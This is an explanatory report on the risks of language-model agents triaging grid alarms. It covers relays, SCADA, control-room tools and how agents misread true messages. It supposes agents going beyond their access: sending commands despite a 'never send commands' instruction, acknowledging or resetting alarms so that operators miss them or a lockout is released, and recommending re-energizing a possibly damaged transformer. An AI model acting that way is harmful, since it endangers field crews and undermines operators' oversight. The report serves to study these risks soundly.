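# Language-model agents in power-system control rooms: the risks of using them to triage incidents

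## How a power system is watched, protected and switched

Electric utilities run their networks from control rooms, where a few operators watch measurements and alarms from substations across a region and send commands to open or close equipment there. Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers and networks that do this, to distinguish them from office IT. Research laboratories and some utilities are now connecting this technology to language-model agents, which are language models that can call other software and choose their own next steps toward a goal. One proposed use for these agents is incident triage, which means working out what an alarm or group of alarms indicates, how urgent it is and what to do first.

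Language-model agents appeal to control rooms mostly because they could speed up work. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the Texas grid operator hopes various kinds of AI will bring faster decisions during grid stress and fewer manual errors. The worry is that an agent could misread an alarm, or mistake which equipment a job covers, and then send a command, or lead an operator to send one, that puts voltage on a line while people are working on it. Judging that risk requires some basic power engineering. Attackers who use AI to break into control systems are a separate subject.

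### From a lightning strike to the screen

Lightning strikes one conductor of a 230-kilovolt overhead line between two substations. For a few millionths of a second, the voltage far exceeds what the insulators can withstand, and an arc jumps across one of them to the steel tower. The lightning ends almost at once, but the arc is hot, conducting gas, and current from the grid now flows through it into the ground. This unintended path is the fault, and the current will keep flowing until something cuts it off.

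A protective relay at each end of the line detects faults from local measurements and trips circuit breakers without human action. A common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to get an impedance. On a healthy line carrying 500 amperes, with each conductor at roughly 133 kilovolts to earth, the result is about 266 ohms. During a fault, the current is limited mainly by the wire between the relay and the fault, so the measured impedance drops sharply. If the whole line has an impedance of 20 ohms and the fault is halfway along it, the relay measures about 10 ohms.

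Engineers typically set such a relay to trip immediately for any fault within about the first 80% of the line, which here means below 16 ohms. They leave out the last 20% because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault beyond the far substation, on a different line. To cover the last 20%, they add a second setting with a short delay, or a communication channel on which the relays at the two ends exchange signals.

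Nobody in the control room takes part in this. Modern relays act within milliseconds, according to *State of Reliability* (2025), the yearly assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. The breaker is slower because it has to pull metal contacts apart and put out the arc between them, which usually takes two to five cycles of the alternating current, still under a tenth of a second.

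Once the breakers at both ends of the line have opened, the arc at the tower goes out and the air around it insulates again. Lightning often leaves no lasting damage, so an automatic recloser closes the breakers after a pause of perhaps a second. If the fault is gone, the line stays in service. If a tree is lying on the line, the relays trip the breakers again, and after a fixed number of attempts the recloser leaves them open.

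What reaches the control room is a burst of text. For one end of the line it might look like this (the names and times are invented):

| Time stamp | Message | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:32.104 | LINE 12 DISTANCE ZONE 1 TRIP | The relay measured an impedance below its first setting |
| 14:07:32.158 | BREAKER 12 OPEN | The breaker's contacts have parted |
| 14:07:32.171 | LINE 12 VOLTAGE LOW | The line is dead |
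| 14:07:33.160 | LINE 12 RECLOSE START | The recloser's pause has ended |
| 14:07:33.229 | BREAKER 12 CLOSED | The breaker has closed again |
| 14:07:33.240 | LINE 12 VOLTAGE NORMAL | The fault has gone |

The far end of the line sends its own list of messages, as do neighbouring substations where the voltage dipped briefly. Equipment on site usually stamps each message with the time of the change, but the messages travel over different channels and can arrive out of order. One harmless lightning strike can easily fill a screen with messages, and a storm front brings many strikes.

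### What the control-room computers do

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) carries these messages. At each substation, a small computer collects two-state conditions, such as "breaker open", and measured values, such as current in amperes. It also has control points through which it receives commands. A command is a structured message that makes equipment change state. SCADA delivers it to the substation and then reports the equipment's new position, if the position sensor works.

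The energy management system, or EMS, sits above SCADA. According to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a National Renewable Energy Laboratory report on language models in control rooms, SCADA monitors and controls the grid, while the EMS does the advanced computation and displays the grid's present and possible future states. One EMS program, the state estimator, takes thousands of slightly inconsistent measurements and finds the set of voltages and flows that fits them best. Another program starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time, and calculates the effect on the rest of the grid.

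The second program tests for N-1 security, which means that the grid can lose any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloading the remaining equipment or becoming unstable. Operators try to keep the grid N-1 secure at all times, so after each loss they adjust it until it can withstand another.

All of this depends on the incoming data. If SCADA shows a breaker as closed when it is open, the EMS may calculate power flows for the wrong grid configuration. NERC calls the EMS essential to operators' awareness, and says that unexpected failures of communication equipment and badly coordinated planned outages can leave operators without a full view of the system.

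### What can break a current, and what comes after

A circuit breaker can interrupt fault current, up to its rating, because its contacts part inside a chamber of gas or vacuum that puts out the arc. A disconnect switch has no such chamber and is essentially a hinged metal blade in open air, so it can break only very small currents. If somebody opens one while the line is carrying load, the arc stretches with the blade and may not go out. It can destroy the switch, reach the next conductor, or burn a person nearby.

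Disconnects are needed because an open breaker does not reliably protect someone working on the line. Its contacts are hidden, the insulation between them can fail, and a single stray command can close it. An open disconnect leaves a visible air gap. The switching steps are routine, but they can be lethal in the wrong order. Operators open the breaker first, then the disconnects on either side of it, then test that the line is dead, and finally connect it to earth. To restore the line, they work in the reverse order.

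Besides distance relays, power systems use differential protection, which engineers prefer for transformers and busbars because a fault there can quickly do expensive damage. Current that enters healthy equipment must also leave it. The relay therefore adds up the currents, counting those flowing in as positive and those flowing out as negative, and corrects for the transformer's ratio. The sum should be close to zero. If it is large, current is escaping inside the protected zone, and the relay trips every breaker around it. Engineers set the threshold above zero, and often make it rise with the load, because the measuring transformers are never perfectly matched.

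A differential trip usually also operates a lockout relay, which blocks those breakers from closing until someone has looked for the cause and reset it. The reasoning is different from that for a line. An arc across an insulator in a thunderstorm probably left nothing behind, and a second try costs little. A fault inside a transformer has probably burned something, and closing the breaker would feed the damage again. (Engineers also say that a line has "gone to lockout" when its recloser has used up its attempts. There too, the breaker stays open until a person has dealt with the cause.)

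Backup protection operates when the first relay or breaker fails. If current is still flowing a fraction of a second after a trip signal, a breaker-failure scheme opens all the neighbouring breakers. Relays at more distant substations provide another layer of backup, with longer delays. Backup protection clears the fault but also disconnects healthy equipment, so the screen shows many trips from places where nothing was wrong.

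### Faults, events, alarms and misoperations

Fault, event and alarm have different meanings, though people outside the trade use them interchangeably. A fault is an unintended physical path for current. An event is any recorded change, including a technician opening a breaker for maintenance. NERC also uses the word more narrowly for disturbances large enough to meet its published reporting criteria. An alarm is a message that the software flags for a person's attention, and a protection alarm means that a relay has operated, failed or lost communication. Many alarms have causes other than faults, and a fault may raise no alarm if the equipment that should have detected it is broken.

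A relay operates correctly when it trips for a fault it was set to cover. It misoperates when it fails to act or acts when it shouldn't. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q3 2025* from WECC, which oversees reliability in the western part of the North American grid, defines the term in roughly this way. Suppose the lightning on line 12 also trips line 14, which was healthy, because somebody entered a wrong relay setting there years ago. Line 14 has an event, an alarm and a misoperation, but no fault. On the screen, its trip message may look exactly like line 12's.

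Misoperations are common enough that anyone doing triage has to allow for them. NERC counted 1,085 in 2024, against 19,370 protection system operations, a rate of 5.6%. The rate in 2020 was 6.4%, and the 2024 count was the lowest from 2020 to 2024. The two most common causes were incorrect settings and relay failures or malfunctions. NERC also found that 34 of the 60 reportable transmission events in 2024 involved a misoperation, so misoperations are far more common in these events than in protection system operations overall.

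The misoperation rate varies widely by region. NERC's counts imply about 12% for the Northeast and a little over 4% for Texas. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports 7.22% for the region that covers much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic, down from above 11% in the late 2010s. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives nearly 6% for the Midwest Reliability Organization's region in 2024 and projects about the same for 2025.

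NERC published a newer continent-wide edition, covering 2025, in June 2026. The American Public Power Association's summary (2026) concentrates on generator outages and data-centre loads and gives no misoperation rate. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives a later rate for the West, 4.3% for the last three months of 2025. Incorrect settings were again the most common cause, with 17 cases. Another ten were classed as "as-left personnel error", which roughly means that someone worked on the equipment and left it in the wrong state. Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, but six in that quarter were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. WECC considers these more serious because the fault stays on the system longer and remote protection has to clear it.

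The 5.6% figure includes relays that failed to trip, which may send no trip message at all, so it isn't quite the chance that a trip message on the operator's screen is a mistake. That chance also depends on the weather. About half of the Northeast's misoperations have historically happened with no fault present, so a trip on a calm night is more suspect than the same trip in a thunderstorm. Utilities classify a misoperation only after engineers have pulled the relay's records, but the operator has to act before then. NERC (2026) plans a first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, intended as a detailed study for protection engineers rather than another set of metrics.

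### The paper side

Suppose the lightning cracked the insulator and a crew has to replace it. The job begins with a work order, which lists the task, the equipment, the time and who will do the work. The line has to be dead for the work, so somebody files an outage request to take it out of service during certain hours. Engineers check whether the grid would keep its N-1 security without the line. They may refuse the request or move the job to a week with milder weather.

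Once they agree, an operator or a specialist writes the switching order, a numbered list of operations: open breaker 12, open the disconnects on each side, check the blades, test for voltage, apply earths. The process is deliberately slow. A second person normally checks the list, and then the operator usually reads each step to a person in the field, who repeats it back, carries it out and confirms it.

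At the end, the operator issues a clearance to the person in charge of the crew, guaranteeing that the named equipment is isolated and will stay isolated while people work on it. Opening a line's breaker is not enough to make the line "deenergized" under US construction rules, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reprints. Equipment meets that definition only if it has no electrical connection to a source, holds no charge and is at the same potential as the earth.

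A hold tag on a switch handle means that people are at work and nobody may operate the switch. If equipment can be controlled remotely, the operator also places a matching tag in SCADA, and many systems then block commands to that device. Tags come off only after the crew has removed its earths, everyone is clear and the person in charge has handed back the clearance.

US safety rules put one person in charge of each clearance. Compliance Training Online's *De-energizing Transmission & Distribution Lines*, which restates the rules, says the employer must designate a crew member to do that job if no system operator oversees the line. A crew may skip the tags only when no other crew is involved and the means of disconnection is accessible, visible and under the sole control of the employee in charge. A breaker that software in a distant control room can close does not meet these conditions.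 OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, also requires workers to learn to recognize electrical hazards before they count as "qualified persons".

### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The developer gives it a goal ("find out why line 12 tripped"), some standing instructions and a description of the tools it may call. The model's output can be an answer or a request in a fixed format, for instance for all alarms from one substation in the last ten minutes. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or hits a limit. Another program may also search the utility's manuals and old incident reports and add passages that look relevant. This is attractive because NERC's standards alone ran to 1,926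 pages when Choi and colleagues counted them, and an operator may need one paragraph of them in a hurry. But the model's only information about the substation is the text it receives, and a wrong passage or an outdated breaker position is added to that text in the same way as correct information.

In the design by Choi and colleagues, the assistant only recommends, and a human operator makes the final decision. They give two reasons: the software is not legally accountable, and it cannot carry out its own suggestions. The second reason depends on which tools developers give the software. If one of those tools sends SCADA commands, the agent that reads alarms can also open a breaker.

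## What access to a control system consists of

"AI in the control room" can mean a chatbot that searches last month's alarm log or software that switches lines. The kinds of access below are ordered from least to most direct, with the tripped line 12 as the example.

| Access | What the agent can do about line 12 | What still has to happen before equipment moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading exported data | Search a copy of yesterday's alarms and relay records | Somebody reads the findings and starts a job |
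| Reading live data | Report that breaker 12 is open now | An operator works out a response and carries it out |
| Drafting a recommendation | Write "probably lightning, close breaker 12" | An operator agrees, finds the breaker in SCADA and sends the command |
| Putting a yes/no action before an operator | Show "Close breaker 12? Y/N" | An operator presses a key |
| Sending commands | Close breaker 12 | Nothing, unless other software blocks the command |

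Exported data and live data differ mainly in age. A copy made at midnight is good enough for finding an alarm that has misbehaved all week, but it is useless for triage because a breaker may have opened or closed since. A utility can provide live data without connecting the agent to the control network by continuously copying its alarms outward over a one-way link. This gives the agent the current state of the grid but no way to change it.

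Replacing a written recommendation with a yes/no prompt can remove one chance for the operator to notice a hold tag. An operator who reads "close breaker 12" still has to find the breaker on the SCADA display, where a hold tag would be visible, then select it and confirm the command. With a prompt, the software has already prepared the command, and the operator may be able to answer without opening that display. A well-built system would still refuse to close a tagged breaker.

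Standing instructions do not reduce an agent's access. Suppose a developer gives an agent an operator's SCADA login, because that is the quickest way to let it read alarms, and adds "never send commands" to its instructions. The agent can still send commands. It probably won't most of the time, but that depends on what text the model produces. A read-only account would let it read alarms without being able to send commands.

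### Reading that changes something

It is easy to tell reading from acting when the action is opening a breaker. Some routine control-room operations are harder to sort.

An agent that acknowledges an alarm moves no equipment, but it may keep operators from seeing the alarm. On a typical SCADA screen, a new alarm flashes and sounds a horn until an operator clicks on it. The click also records that a person has seen the message, and many systems drop an alarm from the list once it has been acknowledged and the condition has cleared. Suppose breaker 12 briefly reports low gas pressure, which could mean that it can't put out an arc. If an agent acknowledges the alarm, the message may disappear before anyone reads it, and the log will look as though a colleague dealt with it. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, want logs to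 identify AI separately from ordinary users and machines. That would correct the log, but it wouldn't prevent the operator from missing the alarm.

Resetting a relay indication looks harmless, but it can erase evidence or remove a lockout. After a trip, a relay keeps a light or flag on to show which of its functions operated, and someone clears it after writing it down. On an old electromechanical relay, the flag may be the only record of what happened. On some digital relays, depending on their settings, the same reset command also releases held outputs. If one of those outputs is keeping a transformer's breakers locked out, the reset removes the lockout too.

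Polling a device, or asking it for its current values, counts as reading, but it can still interfere with SCADA. Old substation devices often share a slow serial line and answer one at a time. At 1,200 bits per second, with ten bits to a character, the line carries 120 characters a second. If SCADA's regular scan takes four seconds and an agent requests an extra reply of 240 characters, the scan takes six. An agent that polls repeatedly could make SCADA's data for every device on that line noticeably older. With some protocols, a device also deletes its stored events once a reader confirms receiving them, so an agent that uses SCADA's connection can cause SCADA to miss events. The agencies also treat data collection as a load on the network. In their worked example, a fictional tool for predicting generator failures, collection must not push the network past 80% of its bandwidth.

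Restarting a communication module is closer to a command. It moves no breaker, but operators in the control room can't monitor or operate the substation until the module comes back. The restart can also affect protection if the module carries signals between the relays at the two ends of a line. In one common arrangement, a relay that detects a fault beyond the far substation is kept from tripping only by a blocking signal from the relay there. If such a fault happens during the restart, the signal never arrives and the relay trips a healthy line.

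A workable rule is to count an operation as an action if it changes anything a device or person relies on, including a record. Acknowledging, resetting and restarting are therefore actions, and so is polling when the link is slow enough for the extra traffic to matter. A developer who groups these operations under "read-only diagnostics" gives the agent more access than the label suggests.

### Which systems have which access

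aLLarMa, from the Electric Power Research Institute, lets an operator ask about alarms in plain English. According to EPRI (2026), it works on both real-time and stored data and answers with a diagram, a table and a written explanation. An operator might ask which alarms are chattering, meaning that they switch on and off over and over. EPRI also claims that it keeps operational data separate from the language model and that guardrails in the design "eliminate hallucinations". That is a strong claim for a developer to make about its own tool. Separation might well stop the model from inventing a table of alarms, but if the model misunderstands the question, the operator could still get a table of real alarms from the wrong hour. None of the functions that EPRI lists sends a command. A 2026 update did add "Basic Suggested Actions", which moves aLLarMa from reading to recommending.

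The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, developed eGridGPT, which Choi and colleagues designed only to make recommendations. Another of the laboratory's tools, SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool), may go further. In an example from Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, measurements from many substations have stopped arriving, and the operator asks SEA-IT to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool's answers include three prompts: "Recycle the link? Y/N", "Re-run power flow? Y/N" and "Redispatch AGC? Y/N".

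Answering Y to these similar-looking prompts would have very different effects. Re-running a power flow repeats a calculation, so a mistaken Y wastes some computing time. Recycling the link presumably restarts a communication link, with the side effects described above. Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts power plants every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance, so redispatching it changes the output of real generators. Kroposki's slides don't specify whether Y sends the command or just opens the right display for the operator. If Y only opens the display, SEA-IT is still only making recommendations. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows a SEA-IT dashboard with a model running on local computers, and lists both assisting the operator and automating repetitive tasks among AI's roles.

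The clearest case of agents in daily use is Genie, which the software vendor OATI built with the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). Most of its work is on outage requests for planned maintenance, though headlines about managing power outages with AI made it sound as if it handled blackouts. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, writing for CAISO in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, say the tool is meant to look for anomalies in these requests, work out which transmission paths they affect and recommend next steps. Operators make the final decision.

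In July 2025, according to Latitude Media, operators were testing four Genie agents one at a time, and OATI hoped to have them in CAISO's outage software by December. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 Year in Review* still refers to a pilot. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that Genie is now in production. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account, although it draws on a conference panel at which a CAISO adviser presented the work.

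One Genie agent writes a nightly report on the next day's outage requests, and another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations. A third monitors critical outages continuously and raises an alert when conditions change, so it must have live or nearly live data. Khuhro also mentions agents that are triggered by events rather than by a person's request. Reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and keep final authority. None of the functions Khuhro describes operates equipment.

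Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services are at an earlier stage. The science news site AZoM reports that they will test AI tools for triage and decision support in the laboratory's operations centre. They hope the tools could help with decisions such as which lines to shut off during a wildfire. Khuhro describes another PNNL design, in which agents fetch grid data, call conventional power-flow software and can rerun the N-1 calculation for an action they recommend.

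Some research agents do send commands, but to simulated grids. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could fix overloads, bad voltages and disconnected sections on small standard test networks, the largest with 69 connection points. The model writes a plan as a list of software calls that open or close switches, place batteries or cut customers' load. Other software runs the plan on a copy of the network and checks whether it fixed the problems without causing new ones. If the plan didn't help or made things worse, the software restores the copy and the model tries again. No person approves any of these steps. Four of the six models solved every scenario, and two smaller ones solved 63% and 44%.

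These success rates don't carry over to a real control room. In the simulation, a plan succeeds if voltages, loadings and connections come out right, and the network has no crews or hold tags. A simulated network is also easy to restore after a bad action, whereas reopening a real breaker doesn't undo an injury to someone who was touching the line. Zhang and colleagues call for human oversight and a period of advisory-only operation before anyone gives such a system live control.

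Many more utilities are trying agents of some kind. In April 2026, Deloitte surveyed one executive at each of 60 investor-owned US utilities and found that 38% of the companies, or about 23, were piloting or deploying agentic AI, defined as autonomous AI that can plan, reason and carry out tasks toward goals with minimal human direction. The survey was about resilience to hazards such as storms and wildfires, and the 38% combines pilots with deployments. Deloitte did not ask about control access, so the figure could include a company whose agent only drafts tree-trimming schedules, and it does not show how many utilities have agents that can operate breakers.

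### The case for giving agents access

Kroposki's case for automation starts with the number of alarms. He gives 1,000 an hour as an example of a flood that operators struggle to process. That is one every 3.6 seconds, too many for anyone to investigate each one properly. He also wants to automate outage studies, which simulate whether the grid can spare a piece of equipment, and gives 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes as the scale.

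CAISO has a similar problem with paperwork. As reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, it receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, according to Khuhro, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes analysts around 40 hours in total. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the job to airport security, because staff must check every entry and a single error can have serious consequences. People get worse at this kind of checking as they tire, so software could plausibly help.

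Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes. Time was also the first measure that OATI and CAISO chose for the pilot, according to Latitude Media. Khuhro gives no figure for how many faulty requests Genie catches or misses. Faster review is useful, but the results would be more persuasive with an error rate.

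AZoM quotes Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, who points out that people can't work at the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Language models can't either. The fastest model in Grid-Agent took almost six seconds on average to fix a small simulated network. Changes within milliseconds need relays and other automatic controls. An agent could still save time on work that takes a person several minutes, such as finding out which of forty alarms came first. Hay himself proposes tools that sort information so that a human can make the decision.

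Most of this supports letting agents read and recommend. Exported data is enough for studying next week's outages, and sorting alarms takes live data but no control rights. Anyone proposing yes/no prompts or direct commands would have to show that the time an operator spends turning advice into a command is causing harm. Kroposki thinks automation should go further, and lists "automation especially in emergency condition" among the functions of future control rooms. One of his examples is the Texas freeze of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts against a typical winter peak of 57. Operators could use faster help in an emergency like that, but emergencies are also when the data tends to be worst. In the SEA-IT example, many substations have stopped sending measurements, and the tool still offers to redispatch the generators.

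### What CISA and its partners advise

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the December 2025 guidance with seven other bodies, including the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The agencies sort uses of AI by the Purdue model, which arranges industrial computers in levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, SCADA at level 2 and site-wide supervision at level 3, with business networks at levels 4 and 5. The agencies place predictive machine learning at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the control side.

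On the ladder, that is mostly access to exported data. The word "typically" describes common practice without ruling out other uses, and the agencies also list AI recommendations to operators among the uses at level 3. A tool that interprets current SCADA alarms for an operator does level 2 or level 3 work, whichever server it runs on, so aLLarMa and SEA-IT are closer to the equipment than the agencies expect language models to be.

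The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology, because they can fabricate plausible but false information. By safety the agencies mean physical safety, including harm to people and property. How much this excludes depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Deciding whether to re-energise line 12 after a trip is part of restoration, but it is also a safety decision if a crew might be on the line. Ranking the breaker's gas-pressure alarm below forty others is arguably a safety decision too, if it means that nobody reads the alarm before the next fault.

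Under the document's Principle 4, on oversight and failsafes, humans are responsible for physical safety. For passive AI, which only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest feeding its output into the utility's existing change-management process. This suits maintenance recommendations, which can wait for a meeting, but not incident triage, where advice may be out of date within minutes.

For active AI, which directly influences control, the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Where AI changes control logic, they want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to bring a person in. They also tell owners to find out in which states the AI fails, to compare its false positives with how often real positives occur, and to plan how to bypass or replace it. They advise owners to limit active control without a human in the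 loop. The guidance is voluntary, and it would restrict command access but not rule it out.

The guidance also favours designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no lasting way back in. This can work for a tool that reads live alarms, but not for a yes/no prompt that sends a command, because the operator's approval has to travel into the control network. The utility would have to open an inbound path for the approval or have the operator enter the command again at a SCADA console. In the second case, the prompt is only a recommendation.

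Where the model runs is a separate matter. Kroposki believes NERC's security rules currently allow no cloud services in this setting, whereas Khuhro reports that PNNL has pointed to demonstrated ways to build compliant cloud applications. Running the model on the utility's own computers helps keep operational data private, but it doesn't limit which commands the agent can send.

### "It only gives advice"

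Developers of these tools usually answer safety concerns by pointing out that the tool only advises and a person decides. That makes the tool safe only if several other things are also true.

The tool must be unable to act, and it must stay that way. Someone has to check its accounts and its list of tools, including operations that don't look like commands, such as restarting a link, and repeat the check after each update. aLLarMa gained suggested actions this year, and OATI told Latitude Media that it expects Genie's library to grow to hundreds of agents. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, a summary of a July 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, raises the possibility that a successful Genie could eventually trigger real-time decisions about power flow. Managers who approved a tool because it only gave advice would need to reconsider before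 letting it trigger such decisions.

The argument also depends on advice having no effect until somebody accepts it. This is roughly right for "close breaker 12", but an operator follows "no action needed" by doing nothing, and so may never explicitly approve it. What the tool leaves out can also have an effect without anyone accepting it. If Genie flags 20 of 500 requests, reviewers will naturally spend their time on those 20, and if one of the other 480 is dangerous, they have no recommendation to reject. CISA and ASD's ACSC list a similar risk of dependence on AI, which is that operators who rely on it can miss something critical when the AI misses it. When Khuhro's panel discussed missed events, part of its answer was that humans provide a second line of defence. They do if they still go through all 500 requests themselves, but Genie is supposed to save them that work.

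An operator may not be present when an agent's advice takes effect, because some advice affects equipment only much later. EPRI is developing another assistant, Raphson, for engineers who run grid studies, and lists "update settings" among the tasks of its protection agent. The agent works with files and simulation software, and has no connection to SCADA. But if an engineer accepts a wrong setting and somebody loads it into a relay, months later the relay may trip the wrong line within milliseconds, with no operator involved. Incorrect settings are already one of the two most common causes of misoperations in NERC's figures. Similarly, if Genie and a reviewer both miss a conflict between two requested outages, operators could take two lines out on the same afternoon while following every switching step correctly.

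The argument depends most on the operator rejecting bad advice. Final authority gives operators the right to reject it, but experiments are needed to show whether they actually catch the errors.

These risks don't make advisory tools a bad idea. An agent that can't send commands can't energise a line by itself, which removes the most direct route to an accident. Operators facing a thousand alarms an hour also make mistakes, and they might do better with advice that is right most of the time. A utility could test this by running the tool through a storm season without showing anyone its output, then comparing its recommendations with what the operators did and what the relay records later showed.

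## Misreading a protection alarm

An agent misreads a protection alarm when it infers the wrong state of the equipment from a true message. For example, "TRANSFORMER 3 DIFFERENTIAL TRIP" can be accurate because the relay operated and the breakers opened, even if the agent wrongly concludes that transformer 3 is healthy. After a misoperation, the message is still true because the relay tripped, but anyone who takes it as proof of a fault has misread it.

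False, missing and invented alarms can lead an operator to the same wrong conclusion as a misread alarm. A false alarm reports a condition that doesn't exist, perhaps because water has got into a cable and bridged a sensor's contacts. An alarm is missing when a real condition produces no message. An invented alarm appears in the language model's answer but not in the SCADA log. Software can catch most invented alarms by looking up every message the agent cites, but this doesn't catch misreadings, because a misread message is in the log.

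### How a true message leads to a wrong conclusion

Many messages have several possible causes. "BREAKER 12 OPEN" appears when a relay trips the breaker, an operator opens it, or a technician tests it during maintenance. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had this problem while working with EPRI and RMIT University on software that links new alarms to similar past incidents. Kelly (2024) explains in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* that the software shouldn't match a breaker opening during a planned outage with an old emergency, or an unplanned opening with old maintenance. Because the alarm text is the same in both cases, the team had to bring in the outage schedule, which AEMO keeps in another system, to tell them apart.

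The order of messages also matters. Suppose breaker 12 trips, recloses onto a fallen tree and trips again. The true sequence is open, closed, open. If the "closed" message takes a slower channel, the agent receives open, open, closed, and may report that the line is back in service. Sorting the messages by their substation time stamps would fix this if the clocks agree and the stamps are precise enough. In the lightning example, the breaker opened 54 milliseconds after the relay operated. AEMO's SCADA data, according to Kelly, has a resolution of one second, so the relay and breaker messages would usually carry the same time. The outage data is only accurate to the minute, and the team had to line up the datasets by hand because their time references were inconsistent.

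Alarm text is also full of local shorthand. Kelly describes the longer descriptions in such data as unstructured, sometimes truncated, and inconsistent in format. In a message that reads "BKR 12 LO", LO might mean lockout at one utility, low gas pressure at another, and at a third that someone has switched the breaker to local control. A language model will tend to pick whichever meaning best fits the surrounding text, while an experienced operator at that utility knows which one is meant.

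An agent may also misread a correct message because it has the network's layout wrong or out of date. In the breaker-and-a-half layout used in some large substations, three breakers in a row serve two lines, so each line connects to the rest of the station through two breakers. If one of those breakers opens, the line stays live through the other. An agent that assumes one breaker per line would take a message that the breaker had opened as evidence that the line is dead. It would make the same mistake if a contractor added a breaker last month and the agent's files still show the old layout.

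An empty alarm list is hard to interpret because it can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarms aren't arriving. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working at 14:14. The operators didn't know, according to the joint US-Canadian task force that later investigated. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and tripped. No alarm sounded for any of them, and the operators carried on as if the grid were normal. Shortly after 16:00, the failures spread beyond Ohio, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

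An agent could easily repeat this mistake. If it requests all alarms from the last ten minutes and the alarm software has stopped, it gets an empty list, as it would on a quiet day. Developers can reduce the risk by making the tool also return the time of the last message from each substation. Some risk would remain, because some serious events produce few alarms even when everything works. Kelly's team first tried to find past incidents by looking for bursts of alarms, but gave up on the method partly because some major incidents had no large burst. Operators logged one of these, a loss on 8 June 2023, as a "non-credible contingency", meaning an event outside those they normally prepare for.

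### A transformer trip, worked through

Suppose a storm is passing over a substation with two large transformers. Lightning causes a fault on a nearby line, and a fraction of a second later transformer 3 trips on differential protection and locks out. The other transformer picks up the load, so no customer loses power, but customers would if that one tripped too.

The agent searches the utility's records and finds that transformer 3 has tripped like this twice before, both times just after a fault on a nearby line. Engineers found nothing wrong with the transformer either time. The agent then writes: "Probable nuisance trip caused by external fault. Reset lockout and re-energize transformer 3."

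It is reasonable to guess that a differential relay has tripped a healthy transformer by mistake, because the relay doesn't measure the transformer's current directly. It relies on smaller measuring transformers that scale the current down. A very large current can saturate these, magnetising their iron cores so strongly that their output collapses for part of each cycle. If this happens on only one side of the main transformer, the relay calculates a difference that doesn't exist and trips the transformer.

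But the same nearby fault could also have damaged transformer 3. Fault current passes through the windings and pushes them apart with great force. This can crack old insulation, and current then arcs between turns of the winding. Either way, the alarms would show a line fault, then a differential trip, then a lockout. The two earlier trips are also inconclusive, since they may have loosened the windings that have now failed.

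Engineers would look for evidence that differs between the two explanations.

| Evidence | If it was a nuisance trip | If there is an internal fault | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay waveform record | Currents in and out match at first, then one measuring transformer's output collapses for part of each cycle | Currents fail to match without any sign of saturation | Within minutes if engineers can reach the relay remotely |
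| Gas relay | No gas and no surge of oil | Gas collects, or oil surges through the pipe | Its alarm arrives in seconds, but somebody has to visit to check for trapped gas |
| Oil analysis | Dissolved gases match the last sample | New acetylene and hydrogen | Hours to days for a laboratory sample |

The waveform record plots the currents the relay measured, with many samples per cycle, and is usually the quickest way to spot saturation. The gas relay sits in the pipe between the transformer's tank and the smaller oil vessel above it. An arc inside the tank breaks down oil into gas, which bubbles up into the relay, and a violent arc pushes a wave of oil through it. If the gas relay hasn't operated, that is reassuring but doesn't prove the transformer is healthy, because the differential zone also includes the insulated terminals outside the tank, where an arc makes no gas in the oil. Acetylene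 in the oil is strong evidence of arcing because it forms in quantity only at very high temperatures. An oil sample taken too soon can still look normal, since the gas needs time to dissolve and spread through the tank.

Very little of this appears in an alarm list. An agent that receives only SCADA text might get only the gas relay's contact from the table. According to Kelly, AEMO's software for matching incidents, for example, compares five features: the substation, the category of alarm, its priority, the identity of the asset and whether the alarm is on or off. The software then calculates a distance between the new alarm and old ones, where zero means identical. Two differential trips of transformer 3 would have a distance of zero even if one was a nuisance trip and the other involved a burned-out winding. The tool works for its intended purpose of pointing an operator to a past event,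 but five features are not enough for an agent to treat the match as a diagnosis.

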